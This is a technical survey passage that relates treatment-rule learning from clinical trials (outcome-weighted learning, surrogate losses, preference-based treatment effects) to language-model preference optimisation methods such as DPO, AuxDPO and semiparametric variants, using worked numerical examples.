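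DRPO's advantage was smaller on HH, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, probably because the labels are noisy and Bradley–Terry does not fit them well. DRPO with a Bradley–Terry model beat PPO in 57% of comparisons and was about level with DPO. A version with a more general preference model, which does not assume that each response has a single score, did best. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this version was about level with the DPO variants designed for noisy labels on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions from outside the training data.

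### Logged probabilities and very large models

When a laboratory logs its own model's sampling probabilities, weighting alone gives an unbiased estimate of the value of any policy that the data cover, as in a randomised trial. In Theorem 7, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is then zero for both DPO and DRPO. If $\beta$ shrinks like $1/\log n$, DPO's bound is within a logarithmic factor of $\sqrt{v/n}$, so most of DRPO's theoretical advantage over DPO disappears.

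The remaining benefit is mainly lower variance. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the variance per comparison is about 1.21 for weighting alone and 0.42 for the doubly robust estimator with the right preference model. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard errors are 3.5 and 2.1 percentage points. A good preference model is hardly necessary, since one that gives every response a 50% chance lowers the variance to 0.47. Most of the gain comes from centring the labels around one half. Kitagawa and Tetenov's subtraction of the mean outcome has the same effect.

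Protection against bias matters when the responses come from a mixture of models, or from models whose probabilities nobody recorded. The developer then has to estimate the reference policy, usually by fine-tuning a model on the recorded responses. If that estimate is poor, a good preference model can still keep the result accurate. But for text both models are likely to be wrong to some extent, and if both errors are large, the bias, which depends on their product, may be large too.

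The regret bound carries over to language models less well than the estimators do. Kitagawa and Tetenov's rules had a VC dimension of about three. Suppose that a language model has a VC dimension $v$ near a billion, roughly the number of parameters in the summarisation models that Xu and colleagues trained, and that there are $n = 100{,}000$ comparisons. Then $\sqrt{v/n}$ is 100, which makes the bound vacuous because a win rate cannot exceed 1. The additional term $v/n$ in Theorem 5 is 10,000. Reducing $\sqrt{v/n}$ to 0.1 would take a hundred billion comparisons.

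A large model may still be able to learn from 100,000 comparisons. Kitagawa and Tetenov's lower bound applies only when $n$ is at least $16v$, so it is uninformative here too. Both bounds also concern the worst case over all distributions, with a learner free to choose any rule in the class. A language model starts from a reference policy that already writes well, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from that policy. An informative guarantee would have to use both the starting policy and the penalty.

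*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) replaces VC dimension with *algorithmic stability*, the idea that a method generalises if swapping one training example barely changes what it learns. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, and that the policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of such a sum. Its main condition, *feature coverage*, is that the training prompts span the features of later prompts, except for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. The policy that maximises the penalised reward on $n$ prompts then falls short of the best by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the number of features. For 100,000 prompts, $1/\sqrt n$ is about 0.003.

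The constants could still be large, because they depend on how unevenly the training data cover the features. Li and colleagues also assume that the possible responses to a prompt have linearly independent features, so there can be no more responses than features. Open-ended text does not meet this condition. For stochastic gradient ascent, the kind of training closest to practice, the guarantee reaches the $1/\sqrt n$ rate only after about $n^4$ steps, which is $10^{20}$ steps for 100,000 prompts. Their experiments are small simulations with 24 and 32 features.

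The setting Li and colleagues study differs from learning from human ratings most in its reward. They assume that training has access to the true reward of every response, so their $n$ counts prompts, and their bound covers only generalisation from training prompts to new ones. This is close to the situation with mathematics or code checked by a program. With human ratings, the reward model is learned from comparisons, and its error adds to the error their bound covers.

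## Replacing the true objective with an easier loss

An estimate of welfare helps in choosing a rule only if a computer can find the rule that maximises it. Kitagawa and Tetenov used integer programming to do this for rules based on two characteristics, but the search becomes slow with many characteristics or a large sample. Most practical methods instead minimise a *surrogate loss*, which is easier to optimise and leads to the same rule under suitable conditions. Examples are outcome-weighted learning (OWL) in medicine and DPO for language models.

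### From welfare to classification

Code the two actions as $+1$ (treat) and $-1$ (do not treat), and write $W_i=Y_i/e(A_i\mid X_i)$ for a patient's outcome divided by the propensity. Each record either matches the rule or does not, so the inverse-propensity estimate of welfare splits into two parts:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W_i\,\mathbf 1\{A_i\neq\pi(X_i)\}.$$

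The first part is the same for every rule, so maximising estimated welfare means minimising the second part, a weighted count of the patients whose actual treatment differs from the rule's. This is a weighted classification problem, where the rule predicts each patient's actual treatment from $x$ and an error on patient $i$ has weight $W_i$.

Guessing which treatment patients were randomly assigned makes sense because the weights depend on their outcomes. In RECOVERY, let the outcome be 1 for survival and 0 for death. Patients who died then have no weight, and survivors keep their inverse-propensity weights of 3 with the drug and 1.5 without. Suppose 300 patients are on ventilators, 100 with the drug and 200 without. At the trial's death rates, about 71 patients survive with the drug, with a total weight of 212, and about 117 survive without it, with a total weight of 176. Guessing "drug"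 for all 300 gives a weighted error of 176, compared with 212 for guessing "no drug", so the rule treats them.

Most rules compute a score $f(x)$ and assign treatment to patients whose score is positive. The *margin* $m=A\,f(X)$ is positive when the rule agrees with the treatment received. The *0–1 loss* is 1 for a negative margin and 0 for a positive one. This loss is flat except for a jump at zero, so its slope can't be used to decide which way to adjust the score. Minimising it is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

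Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules Using Outcome Weighted Learning*, replaced the 0–1 loss with the *hinge loss*, $\max(0,1-m)$, which support vector machines use for ordinary classification. OWL minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{Y_i}{e(A_i\mid X_i)}\max\big(0,\,1-A_i f(X_i)\big)+\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2 .$$

The hinge loss is convex, so if no outcome is negative, the whole expression is convex and standard software can find its global minimum. The last term penalises complicated scores, and analysts usually choose its weight $\lambda$ by cross-validation. For example, *Optimizing Allocation to Telehealth and In-Person Prolonged Exposure for Women Veterans* used OWL to match patients to in-person or remote trauma therapy, and chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation.

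To see why the hinge loss gives the right rule with enough data, take a single kind of patient $x$ and a score between $-1$ and $1$. Averaging over the two treatments, the expected loss is

$$\mu(x,1)\,(1-f)+\mu(x,-1)\,(1+f)=\mu(x,1)+\mu(x,-1)-f\,\big[\mu(x,1)-\mu(x,-1)\big].$$

If treatment gives the better average outcome, this is smallest at $f=1$, and otherwise at $f=-1$. Zhao and colleagues proved that OWL approaches the best rule as the sample grows, and tested it in simulations and on data from patients with chronic depression.

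### What a constant does to the learned rule

OWL cannot use negative outcomes directly, because a hinge loss with a negative weight is no longer convex and can fall without limit. This problem arises in *Variable selection for estimating optimal treatment regimes with multiple treatments*, which analyses a trial where patients with chronic depression received cognitive behavioural therapy, the drug nefazodone, or both. The outcome for the 577 patients who completed 12 weeks was their score on the Hamilton scale, on which lower is better. The analysis flips the sign so that larger numbers are better, which makes the outcome negative for everyone who still has symptoms. The obvious fix is to add a constant to every outcome.

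But the constant can change the rule. *Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules for Ordinal Treatments* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two patients who both received the treatment and had outcomes of −10 and 10. Adding 15 makes these 5 and 25. With a propensity of one half, the total weighted error of each possible rule is as follows.

| Rule | Original outcomes | After adding 15 |
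|---|---|---|
| Treat both | 0 | 0 |
| Treat only the second patient | −20 | 10 |
| Treat only the first patient | 20 | 50 |
| Treat neither | 0 | 60 |

With the original outcomes, the best rule treats only the patient who did well. After the shift, the best rule treats both.

This is the finite-sample problem that Kitagawa and Tetenov noticed in EWM. Adding a positive constant favours rules that repeat the treatments patients happened to get, and larger constants strengthen this effect. Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues (2015), in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules*, note that a very large constant makes all the weights nearly equal, so OWL just learns to predict the randomised assignments. The problem is worst in small trials and with flexible rules, which can reproduce the assignments most closely.

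The original outcomes aren't a safe guide either. The first patient's −10 might have been −20 without the treatment. An outcome is good or bad only in comparison with what similar patients could expect, so Zhou and colleagues subtract an estimate of that expectation. Their method, *residual weighted learning*, replaces $Y$ with $Y-g(X)$, where

$$g(x)=\frac{\mu(x,1)+\mu(x,-1)}{2}.$$

Subtracting any function $g$ of $x$ alone from the outcome changes the expected weighted error of every rule by the same amount, so the best rule stays the same. The choice of $g$ affects only the noise. For a given rule, the variance is smallest if $g$ is the expected outcome under the treatment the rule does *not* choose. Since the rule is unknown at this stage, Zhou and colleagues use the average of the expected outcomes under the two treatments.

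In one example, the expected outcome is $3X+XA$, where $A$ is 1 for treated patients and −1 for untreated ones, so treatment helps patients with a positive $X$ and harms those with a negative $X$. An untreated patient with $X=1$ should have been treated but has an expected outcome of 2. An untreated patient with $X=-1$ was correctly left untreated but has an expected outcome of −2. OWL therefore gives more weight to the wrong decision. Subtracting $3X$ leaves residuals of −1 for the wrong decision and +1 for the right one.

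About half of the residuals are negative, so the convexity problem returns. Zhou and colleagues use a *smoothed ramp loss*, which levels off at 2 for large negative margins. This limits the influence of outliers, but the loss is not convex, so the algorithm may stop at a local minimum. Chen and colleagues keep the problem convex by flipping the label when an outcome is negative. A treated patient with a negative outcome becomes an example of someone who should not be treated, weighted by the outcome's size. This handles negative outcomes but doesn't determine where zero should be, and if all the outcomes are positive, the method reduces to ordinary OWL. Combining it with residuals would address both problems. Other variants of OWL use doubly robust weights, as Zhao, Laber and colleagues (2019) did for data in which doctors chose the treatments, or extend the method to several stages of treatment.

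### Baselines in reinforcement learning

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning make a similar correction. In its simplest form, training samples a response $a$ and changes the model's parameters in the direction $r(x,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x)$, which makes the response more likely if its reward is positive. Subtracting a *baseline* $b(x)$ from the reward leaves the average direction unchanged, because probabilities add up to one:

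$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,b(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)=0.$$

Suppose a model chooses between two responses with equal probability, their rewards are 11 and 10, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the first. Without a baseline, the update is 5.5 when the model samples the first response and −5 when it samples the second. The average is 0.25, but each update is about twenty times as large as the average and mostly reinforces whichever response the model sampled. OWL similarly tends to favor the treatments patients received. With a baseline of 10.5, the update is 0.25 in both cases.

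PPO usually trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later method, samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average reward. Both baselines estimate the average reward under the current policy, whereas residual weighted learning gives the two treatments equal weight. Omitting the baseline also does less lasting harm in reinforcement learning than in OWL. OWL learns from one fixed sample, so an unlucky set of treatment assignments affects the final rule. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new responses, so much of the noise averages out, although training without a baseline is slower and less stable.

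The problem does not arise when fitting a reward model or running DPO, where any constant cancels.

### When the best rule is outside the class

Residual weighted learning approaches the best possible rule for any data distribution if its score is flexible enough. But Zhou and colleagues also prove that any method can converge arbitrarily slowly for some distributions. Restricting the class of rules allows the guarantees of empirical welfare maximization, and governments and hospitals often want a restricted class anyway, for reasons such as fairness or ease of explanation. But with a restricted class, a surrogate loss can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data.

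The usual justification for surrogates assumes that the class contains the best rule of any kind. Zhang (2004) and Bartlett and colleagues (2006) showed that, under this assumption, a loss only needs to be *classification-calibrated*, meaning that minimising it separately at each $x$ gives a score with the right sign. The hinge loss, the exponential loss $e^{-m}$ used by AdaBoost, and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ all have this property. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov dropped the assumption in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021).

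Suppose that 100 patients have a mild, moderate or severe illness, and that a hospital may treat milder cases only if it also treats all the more severe ones. Each patient's record is labeled "treat" or "do not treat", and all errors count equally. The label is "treat" for 80% of the 20 mild cases, 30% of the 40 moderate cases and 80% of the 40 severe cases. The best unrestricted rule treats the mild and severe cases and makes 24 errors, but the hospital may not use it because it leaves the moderate cases untreated. For each permitted rule, the table gives the number of errors and the lowest total loss that any score whose signs match the rule can achieve.

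| Rule | Errors | Hinge | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 60 | 84 | 96.7 | 66.0 |
| Treat severe cases | 36 | 60 | 88.7 | 58.3 |
| Treat moderate and severe cases | 52 | 76 | 92.0 | 61.6 |
| Treat everybody | 40 | 64 | 88.0 | 57.8 |

Treating only the severe cases gives the fewest errors and the lowest hinge loss, but treating everybody gives the lowest exponential and logistic losses. Kitagawa and colleagues give an example with the same pattern, in which minimizing the exponential loss leads to treating all three groups and minimizing the hinge loss leads to treating only the last.

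The reason is how much weight each loss gives a clear case relative to an unclear one. If a share $\eta$ of a group has the label "treat", then treating the group changes its error rate by $1-2\eta$ compared with not treating it. A wrong decision therefore adds 0.6 errors per mild case and 0.4 per moderate case. The hinge loss gives the same differences, and each hinge figure in the table is the number of errors plus 24. For the exponential loss, the differences are 0.20 and 0.08, so a mild case counts about two and a half times as much as a moderate one instead of one and a half times. As a result, the 20 mild cases outweigh the 40 moderate ones.

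Kitagawa and colleagues prove that, among classification-calibrated losses, only the hinge loss (up to rescaling and adding a constant) ranks rules as the 0–1 loss does for every distribution and every class of permitted rules. The result also holds with unequal weights, so it covers OWL and learning from doubly robust scores. Other losses can still choose the right rule, as all three losses would in the example if there were 60 moderate cases.

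However, the theorem lets the score take any shape, as long as it leads to a permitted rule. Practical methods usually restrict the score itself, for example to a straight line, and then even the hinge loss can fail. In Kitagawa and colleagues' example, $x$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the shares of positive labels are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. The score must have the form $f(x)=c_0+c_1x$ with $c_1\ge 0$, and must stay between −1 and 1. The best permitted rule treats only $x=2$ and has an error rate of $(0.6+0.2+0.2)/3$, or 0.33. A linear score can produce this rule. But the expected hinge loss is

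$$1-\tfrac13\big[0.2f(0)-0.6f(1)+0.6f(2)\big]=1-\tfrac13\big[0.2c_0+0.6c_1\big],$$

which is smallest at $c_0=-1$ and $c_1=1$. The scores are then −1, 0 and 1. Kitagawa and colleagues count a score of zero as positive, so the rule treats $x=1$ as well, and the error rate rises to 0.53.

This failure depends on how a score of zero is counted, but a small change to the example produces a failure under any convention. If the share at $x=0$ is 0.7 instead of 0.6, the hinge loss is smallest for a constant score of 1, which treats everybody. The error rate is then 0.43, compared with 0.37 for treating only $x=2$.

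A straight line cannot stay at −1 for the first two groups and then jump to 1. Kitagawa and colleagues show that the hinge loss works again if the class includes such a step function for every permitted rule, and if cutting any score in the class at any level gives a permitted rule. The class of all scores that never decrease with $x$ meets both conditions, and minimising the hinge loss over it is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. Kitagawa and colleagues do not know of a general way to build classes that meet both conditions and keep the problem convex.

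### DPO with a limited model

DPO also trains a classifier with a surrogate loss. The label is the response the rater preferred, the margin is the difference between the two responses in the model's *implicit reward*, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the loss is logistic. DPO's derivation assumes that the model can represent every possible assignment of probabilities to responses. A real model has a limited number of parameters, so it can represent only some implicit rewards.

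Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO learns in that case. Assume that Bradley–Terry holds with true reward $r^*$, and write $p_r$ for the preference probability that a reward $r$ implies. Let $n_{x,a,a'}$ be the number of times raters compared $a$ with $a'$ for prompt $x$, and $\mathcal R_\beta$ the set of implicit rewards that the model can represent. With unlimited data in these proportions, DPO finds

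$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R_\beta}\sum_{x,a,a'}n_{x,a,a'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{r^*}(a\succ a'\mid x)\,\|\,p_r(a\succ a'\mid x)\big).$$

If the model can represent the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, the minimum is zero and it does not matter how often raters compared each pair. Otherwise, DPO projects the true reward onto the rewards the model can represent, with the closest fit on the pairs that raters compared most often.

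Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses that shows how badly this substitution can turn out. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$, with probabilities proportional to $(e^{\theta},e^{-\theta},1)$. The reference policy, $\theta=0$, gives each response a probability of one third, so its average reward is 1.00. The implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, up to a common constant, so raising the implicit reward of response 1 always lowers that of response 2.

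Let $\beta=2$, and suppose raters compare only responses 1 and 3. The true difference in reward is 1 and the model's is $2\theta$, so DPO sets $\theta=0.5$. The probabilities become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The best response has lost almost half of its probability, and the average reward has fallen to $0.51+2\times0.19$, or about 0.88. Other proportions of comparisons give different results:

| Comparisons | $\theta$ | Average reward |
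|---|---|---|
| All between 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 90% between 1 and 3, 5% for each other pair | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Equal numbers for each pair | −0.21 | 1.08 |
| All between 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 1.09 |

A developer who knew the true rewards and maximised average reward minus the KL penalty would get $\theta\approx-0.33$ and an average reward of 1.13. Two-stage RLHF could achieve this in the second row, because a reward model with a separate number for each response would learn all three rewards exactly from unlimited data, however rare some of the comparisons were. It could not do so in the first row, because nobody compared response 2 with anything.

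The failure also requires some pairs to be more common in the data than others. If the compared pairs came from the reference policy, each pair would be equally common, and DPO would improve the policy. The failure is more likely with datasets that pool responses from several models or that developers have filtered.

The analogy between DPO and the result of Kitagawa and colleagues is real but limited. In both cases, a surrogate that works when the class is rich enough can lead to a worse choice when the class is too small, even with unlimited data. DPO is closest to their linear example, because it restricts the form of the score as well as the resulting decisions. But their theorem covers a choice between two actions, with a weighted count of errors as the true objective, whereas DPO targets a randomised policy that maximises average reward minus a KL penalty.

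The two failures also have different causes, and neither theorem implies the other. The exponential loss failed in the hospital example because it gave too much weight to clear cases. DPO fails in the three-response example because raters compared one pair far more often than the others. Switching to the hinge loss would not help, because response 1 beats response 3 in 73% of comparisons, so the expected hinge loss is smallest at a margin of 1, which again gives $\theta=0.5$.

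### A proposed repair

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified method, *AuxDPO*, based on how two-stage RLHF behaves when $\beta$ is large. The parameters then move only a short way from the reference policy, and the reward affects this step only through the average of $r(x,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$. In the three-response example, that average is $(r_1-r_2)/3$, so raising the first two rewards by the same amount, or changing the third, does not change the step.

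AuxDPO therefore adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to each response's implicit reward, and requires the average of $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to be zero. In the example, this means $\delta_1=\delta_2$. The model can now fit the true rewards exactly, with $\theta=-0.25$, $\delta_1=\delta_2=1.5$ and $\delta_3=0$:

$$(-0.5,\;0.5,\;0)+(1.5,\;1.5,\;0)=(1,\;2,\;0).$$

The average reward is 1.09, close to the 1.13 of the exact solution. Because the fit is exact, the proportions of comparisons no longer matter, provided the comparisons connect all three responses. If raters compare only responses 1 and 3, the $\delta$s can fit the data for any $\theta$, so the comparisons cannot determine $\theta$.

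For a real model, AuxDPO learns two extra numbers per comparison and replaces the strict requirement with a penalty. The theory does not fully cover this version. A large model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the vectors $\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ will usually be linearly independent, and then only $\delta=0$ meets the requirement exactly. AuxDPO with $\delta=0$ is the same as DPO, so any benefit must come from values of $\delta$ that slightly violate the requirement.

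The reported gains are nevertheless large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained it either on other questions from the same set, with the correct answer as the preferred response, or on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of AI-rated responses. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% of the test questions correctly. IPO and DPOP are other variants of DPO.

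| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPOP | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO made the model worse in several subjects. In history, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6%, whereas AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%. Gopalan and colleagues also tested two smaller models and checked whether each model gave the preferred response a higher score than the rejected one. AuxDPO did best in nearly all of these comparisons too. An exception was Llama 3.2 1B, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, where IPO improved accuracy by 14.6% relative to the untrained model and AuxDPO by 12.5%.

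These experiments do not establish that AuxDPO works by correcting the projection. Its separate adjustable number for each response could also help by absorbing mistaken labels, which would improve training even for a model that could represent the true reward. An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding the model and the responses fixed and varying only how often each pair appears. The theory predicts that this would change DPO's results but not AuxDPO's.

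## What a comparison reveals and what a measured outcome reveals

In the three-response example, two-stage RLHF could learn all three rewards exactly from unlimited comparisons. This depended on the Bradley–Terry model, because raters report only which response they prefer, not the rewards themselves. In statistics, data *identify* a quantity if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would determine its value, and trials and ratings identify different quantities.

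In a trial, each patient gets only one treatment, and researchers measure the outcome. This identifies the average outcome under each treatment, but estimating how often one treatment would work better than another for the same patient requires extra assumptions. Ratings identify how often people prefer one response to another, because each rater sees both. They do not record how much better the preferred response is, so estimating the average size of the difference also requires extra assumptions.

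### How many patients does a drug help?

Among RECOVERY's patients on ventilators, 70.7% survived with dexamethasone and 58.6% without it. The difference of 12.1 percentage points is the share of patients the drug saved minus the share it killed. If it killed nobody, it saved 12.1%. But the same figures would arise if it saved all of the 41.4% who would otherwise have died and killed another 29.3% who would otherwise have lived, and a larger trial could not show which of these happened.

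Parnas, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning*, use coin flips to prove that trial data cannot determine how often one treatment does better than another for the same patient. Suppose that half of patients recover under each of two treatments. If the same patients recover under both, the first treatment never does better than the second. If a patient's two potential outcomes are independent, the first does better for a quarter of patients. Both cases produce identical trial data. The average effect can still be determined from these data because it is a difference between two group means, but the probability of a win depends on how each patient's two outcomes are paired.

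Parnas and colleagues therefore replace the question with one that a trial can answer. They compare a treated patient $i$ with a *different*, untreated patient $j$ who has the same recorded characteristics:

$$\mathrm{CPTE}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\big(Y_i(1)\mid Y_j(0)\big)\;\big|\;X_i=X_j=x\,\big].$$

The *preference function* $w$ scores the first outcome against the second, for example 1 for a win, one half for a tie and 0 for a loss. It can also compare patients on several outcomes in order of importance. In a heart-failure study, it might compare deaths first, then strokes if both patients survived, then hospital stays. CPTE stands for conditional preference treatment effect.

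Trial data identify the CPTE under the usual assumptions of unconfoundedness and overlap, provided one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Estimating it takes more than the average outcome with and without treatment, because the chance of a win depends on the whole distribution of outcomes. One method takes the $k$ treated and $k$ untreated patients most similar to $x$ and scores all $k^2$ pairs. The resulting rule gives the treatment if the treatment wins more often than it loses.

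The CPTE equals the same-person win probability if $x$ includes everything that affects which outcome is better, or if a patient's two potential outcomes are independent given $x$. Parnas and colleagues consider the second condition unlikely, and unrecorded genetic differences could violate the first. To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose that treatment raises a health score from 2 to 3 for 70% of patients and lowers it from 4 to 1 for the other 30%, with nothing in $x$ to distinguish the groups. A treated patient then beats a randomly chosen untreated one only when both come from the larger group, which has a probability of $0.7^2$, or 49%. A rule based on the CPTE would therefore withhold a treatment that helps most patients.

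The experiments were more encouraging. In one simulation, the first treatment gave patients a benefit of about 0.3. The second gave about 85% of them nothing and the rest a benefit of about 3. The second has the higher mean, 0.45, but the first wins about 72% of the time. Parnas and colleagues trained the methods 50 times at each sample size, from 30 to 10,000 patients. As the data grew, methods that estimated whole distributions generally approached the rule with the most wins, and methods that estimated means approached the opposite rule. The simulation's design made this split expected, since the two criteria disagreed for every simulated patient. A more informative test gave each patient's two potential outcomes a correlation of 0.7 or −0.7. The learned rules hardly changed, but the estimates of how often they would win converged to the wrong number.

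A second experiment used pupils from a Tennessee study of class sizes, 1,762 in small classes and 4,109 in regular ones. It ranked pupils' results first by whether they stayed in the study until first grade, then by maths score. Parnas and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with draws from a neural network fitted to them, so they knew which rule was best. Rules taken directly from estimated means did worse than the best rule for keeping pupils in the study, which ignores maths scores. Rules based on distributions overtook that rule as the sample grew.

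### From win probabilities to reward differences

With ratings, the win probability is the easy part. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that consistency, unconfoundedness and overlap, applied to prompts and pairs of responses, identify it for every pair. The reward difference then follows by inverting the logistic function:

$$r(x,a)-r(x,a')=\sigma^{-1}\big(P(a\succ a'\mid x)\big).$$

The *link function* turns a reward gap into a probability. Bradley–Terry assumes it is logistic, and the sizes of the gaps depend on that assumption. Suppose one response wins 73% of its comparisons against an opponent and another wins 95% against the same opponent. The second gap is 3.0 times the first with the logistic link, 2.7 times if the noise in raters' judgments follows a normal distribution, and 7.2 times if it follows a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

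This doesn't matter for picking the best response to a single prompt, because every increasing link puts the responses in the same order. It does matter under a KL penalty, where the best policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. It also matters when choosing between a large gain on some prompts and small gains on many.

Comparisons among three responses give some information about the link, because reward gaps add. If $a$ beats $b$ 73% of the time and $b$ beats $c$ 73% of the time, the gap between $a$ and $c$ is twice the gap between $a$ and $b$. The logistic link predicts that $a$ beats $c$ 88% of the time, the normal link 89%, and the Cauchy link 84%. Telling the logistic link from the normal link would take thousands of labels, but larger departures from Bradley–Terry are easier to detect.

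### Learning a policy without knowing the link

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, uses this additivity to drop the assumption of a known link. He looks for the policy with the highest average reward whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most a budget $\kappa$. If the budget is tight enough to matter, the solution has the same form as with a KL penalty, with a weight $\beta^*$ that uses up the budget exactly. Now suppose that the policy class contains this best policy, $\pi^*$. For any policy $\pi_\theta$ in the class, define the *index* $t_\theta(x,a,a')$ of a pair of responses as DPO's margin without the factor $\beta$, which is the difference between the two values of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. By the same cancellation as in DPO, the best policy's index $t^*$ is the true reward gap divided by $\beta^*$. If $\Phi$ is the unknown link,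 then

$$P(a\succ a'\mid x)=\Phi\big(\beta^*\,t^*(x,a,a')\big)=\Psi\big(t^*(x,a,a')\big).$$

The function $\Psi$ is the link with its scale changed, so it is also unknown and increasing. Econometricians call this a *single-index model* because the prompt and the two texts affect the label only through one number. DPO assumes that $\Psi$ is logistic.

We can recover the best policy without knowing $\Psi$ because the policy does not depend on the scale of the reward. If we double every reward gap and then adjust $\beta$ to meet the KL budget, we get the same policy. So we only need to learn the index up to a positive multiple. The labels alone determine it only up to an increasing transformation, since an unknown link could absorb any such transformation. But the gap between $a$ and $c$ must equal the gap between $a$ and $b$ plus the gap between $b$ and $c$. If there are at least three responses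 and their gaps are varied enough, the only transformations that preserve these sums are multiplications by a constant.

The argument still needs the same link for every prompt and pair of responses. This assumption fails if raters guess more often on difficult prompts, and it generally fails if the data pool raters who disagree. If the noise can vary from pair to pair and we know only that its median is zero, comparisons reveal which response has the higher reward but generally not by how much. Manski studied this weaker model in his 1975 paper. Kallus also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy. DPO went wrong in the three-response example because that assumption failed, so his theorems do not cover that case.

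Kallus proposes three learning methods:

- *Profiled* (PSPO) fits the best non-decreasing link to the labels for each candidate policy, and keeps the policy with the highest likelihood.
- *Orthogonalized* (OSPO) estimates the link for each candidate by a smooth regression of the labels on the index. Small errors in this regression have only a second-order effect on the policy, much as in doubly robust estimation. The method can't distinguish an index from its negative, so a final check has to make sure that the index rises with the labels.
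- *Ranking* (RSPO) needs no link at all. It takes one pair in which the first response won and another in which the first response lost, and looks for a policy that gives the first pair the higher index.

The table gives the order of the error bounds, leaving out logarithmic factors in the last column. The error is the distance between the learned index and the true one after the best rescaling, and it bounds how far the policy's probabilities can be from the best ones. The middle column is for a policy class with finite complexity $v$, similar to a VC dimension, and the last column is for an example of a much more flexible class.

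| Method | Finite complexity $v$ | Flexible class |
|---|---|---|
| PSPO | Converges, no known rate | Converges, no known rate |
| OSPO | $\sqrt{v\log n/n}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |
| RSPO | $\sqrt{v\log n/n}$ | $n^{-1/12}$ |

For the flexible class, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data with OSPO and 4,096 times as much with RSPO. The ranking objective is a step function, like the 0–1 loss, so in practice Kallus replaces it with a logistic loss on the sum of two DPO margins from different comparisons. The RSPO theorem does not apply to this version.

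He first tested the methods on simulated problems with 20 features, 10 possible actions and 1,000 comparisons, repeated 1,000 times. The labels came from the link

$$\Phi(u)=\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big).$$

With $s=0$ the link is logistic, and a reward gap of 1 gives the better action a 98% chance of winning. With $s=1.5$, the largest value tested, the same gap gives it only a 56% chance, though a gap of 2 gives it 94%. At a KL budget of 0.2, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. As $s$ grew, DPO's average reward fell. RSPO's fell too, but less than DPO's when $s$ was small. PSPO's reward stayed roughly flat but was not especially high, and OSPO did best throughout.

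The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba. Kallus sampled two responses to each of 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, scored them with an existing reward model, rescaled the score differences to a standard deviation of 1, and drew artificial labels using a similar family of links. At a KL budget of 0.5, the methods again performed about equally under a logistic link, and DPO again did relatively worse as the link became less like the logistic. But this time OSPO and PSPO were unstable, and the practical version of RSPO was the most stable of the new methods.

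This is thin evidence about language models. Kallus ran only four replications, trained for 100 steps of four comparisons each, and evaluated each policy on 64 prompts from the same set he had used for the training data. He presents the results as qualitative. No human supplied a label, so the experiment does not show how far real raters depart from the logistic link, or therefore how much DPO loses in practice.

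### Win rate and average reward

Comparisons reveal win probabilities directly, so a developer could maximise the win rate without considering reward sizes. But the policy with the higher win rate may have the lower average reward.

Take an opponent whose responses always have a reward of 0, and suppose that Bradley–Terry holds. A policy whose responses always have a reward of 1 wins 73% of the time. A second policy has a reward of 5 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half. Its win rate is

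$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(5)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-2)=\tfrac12(0.993)+\tfrac12(0.119)\approx 0.56,$$

although its average reward is higher, at 1.5. The logistic curve flattens out, so once a response is almost certain to win, a further increase in its reward adds almost nothing to the win rate.

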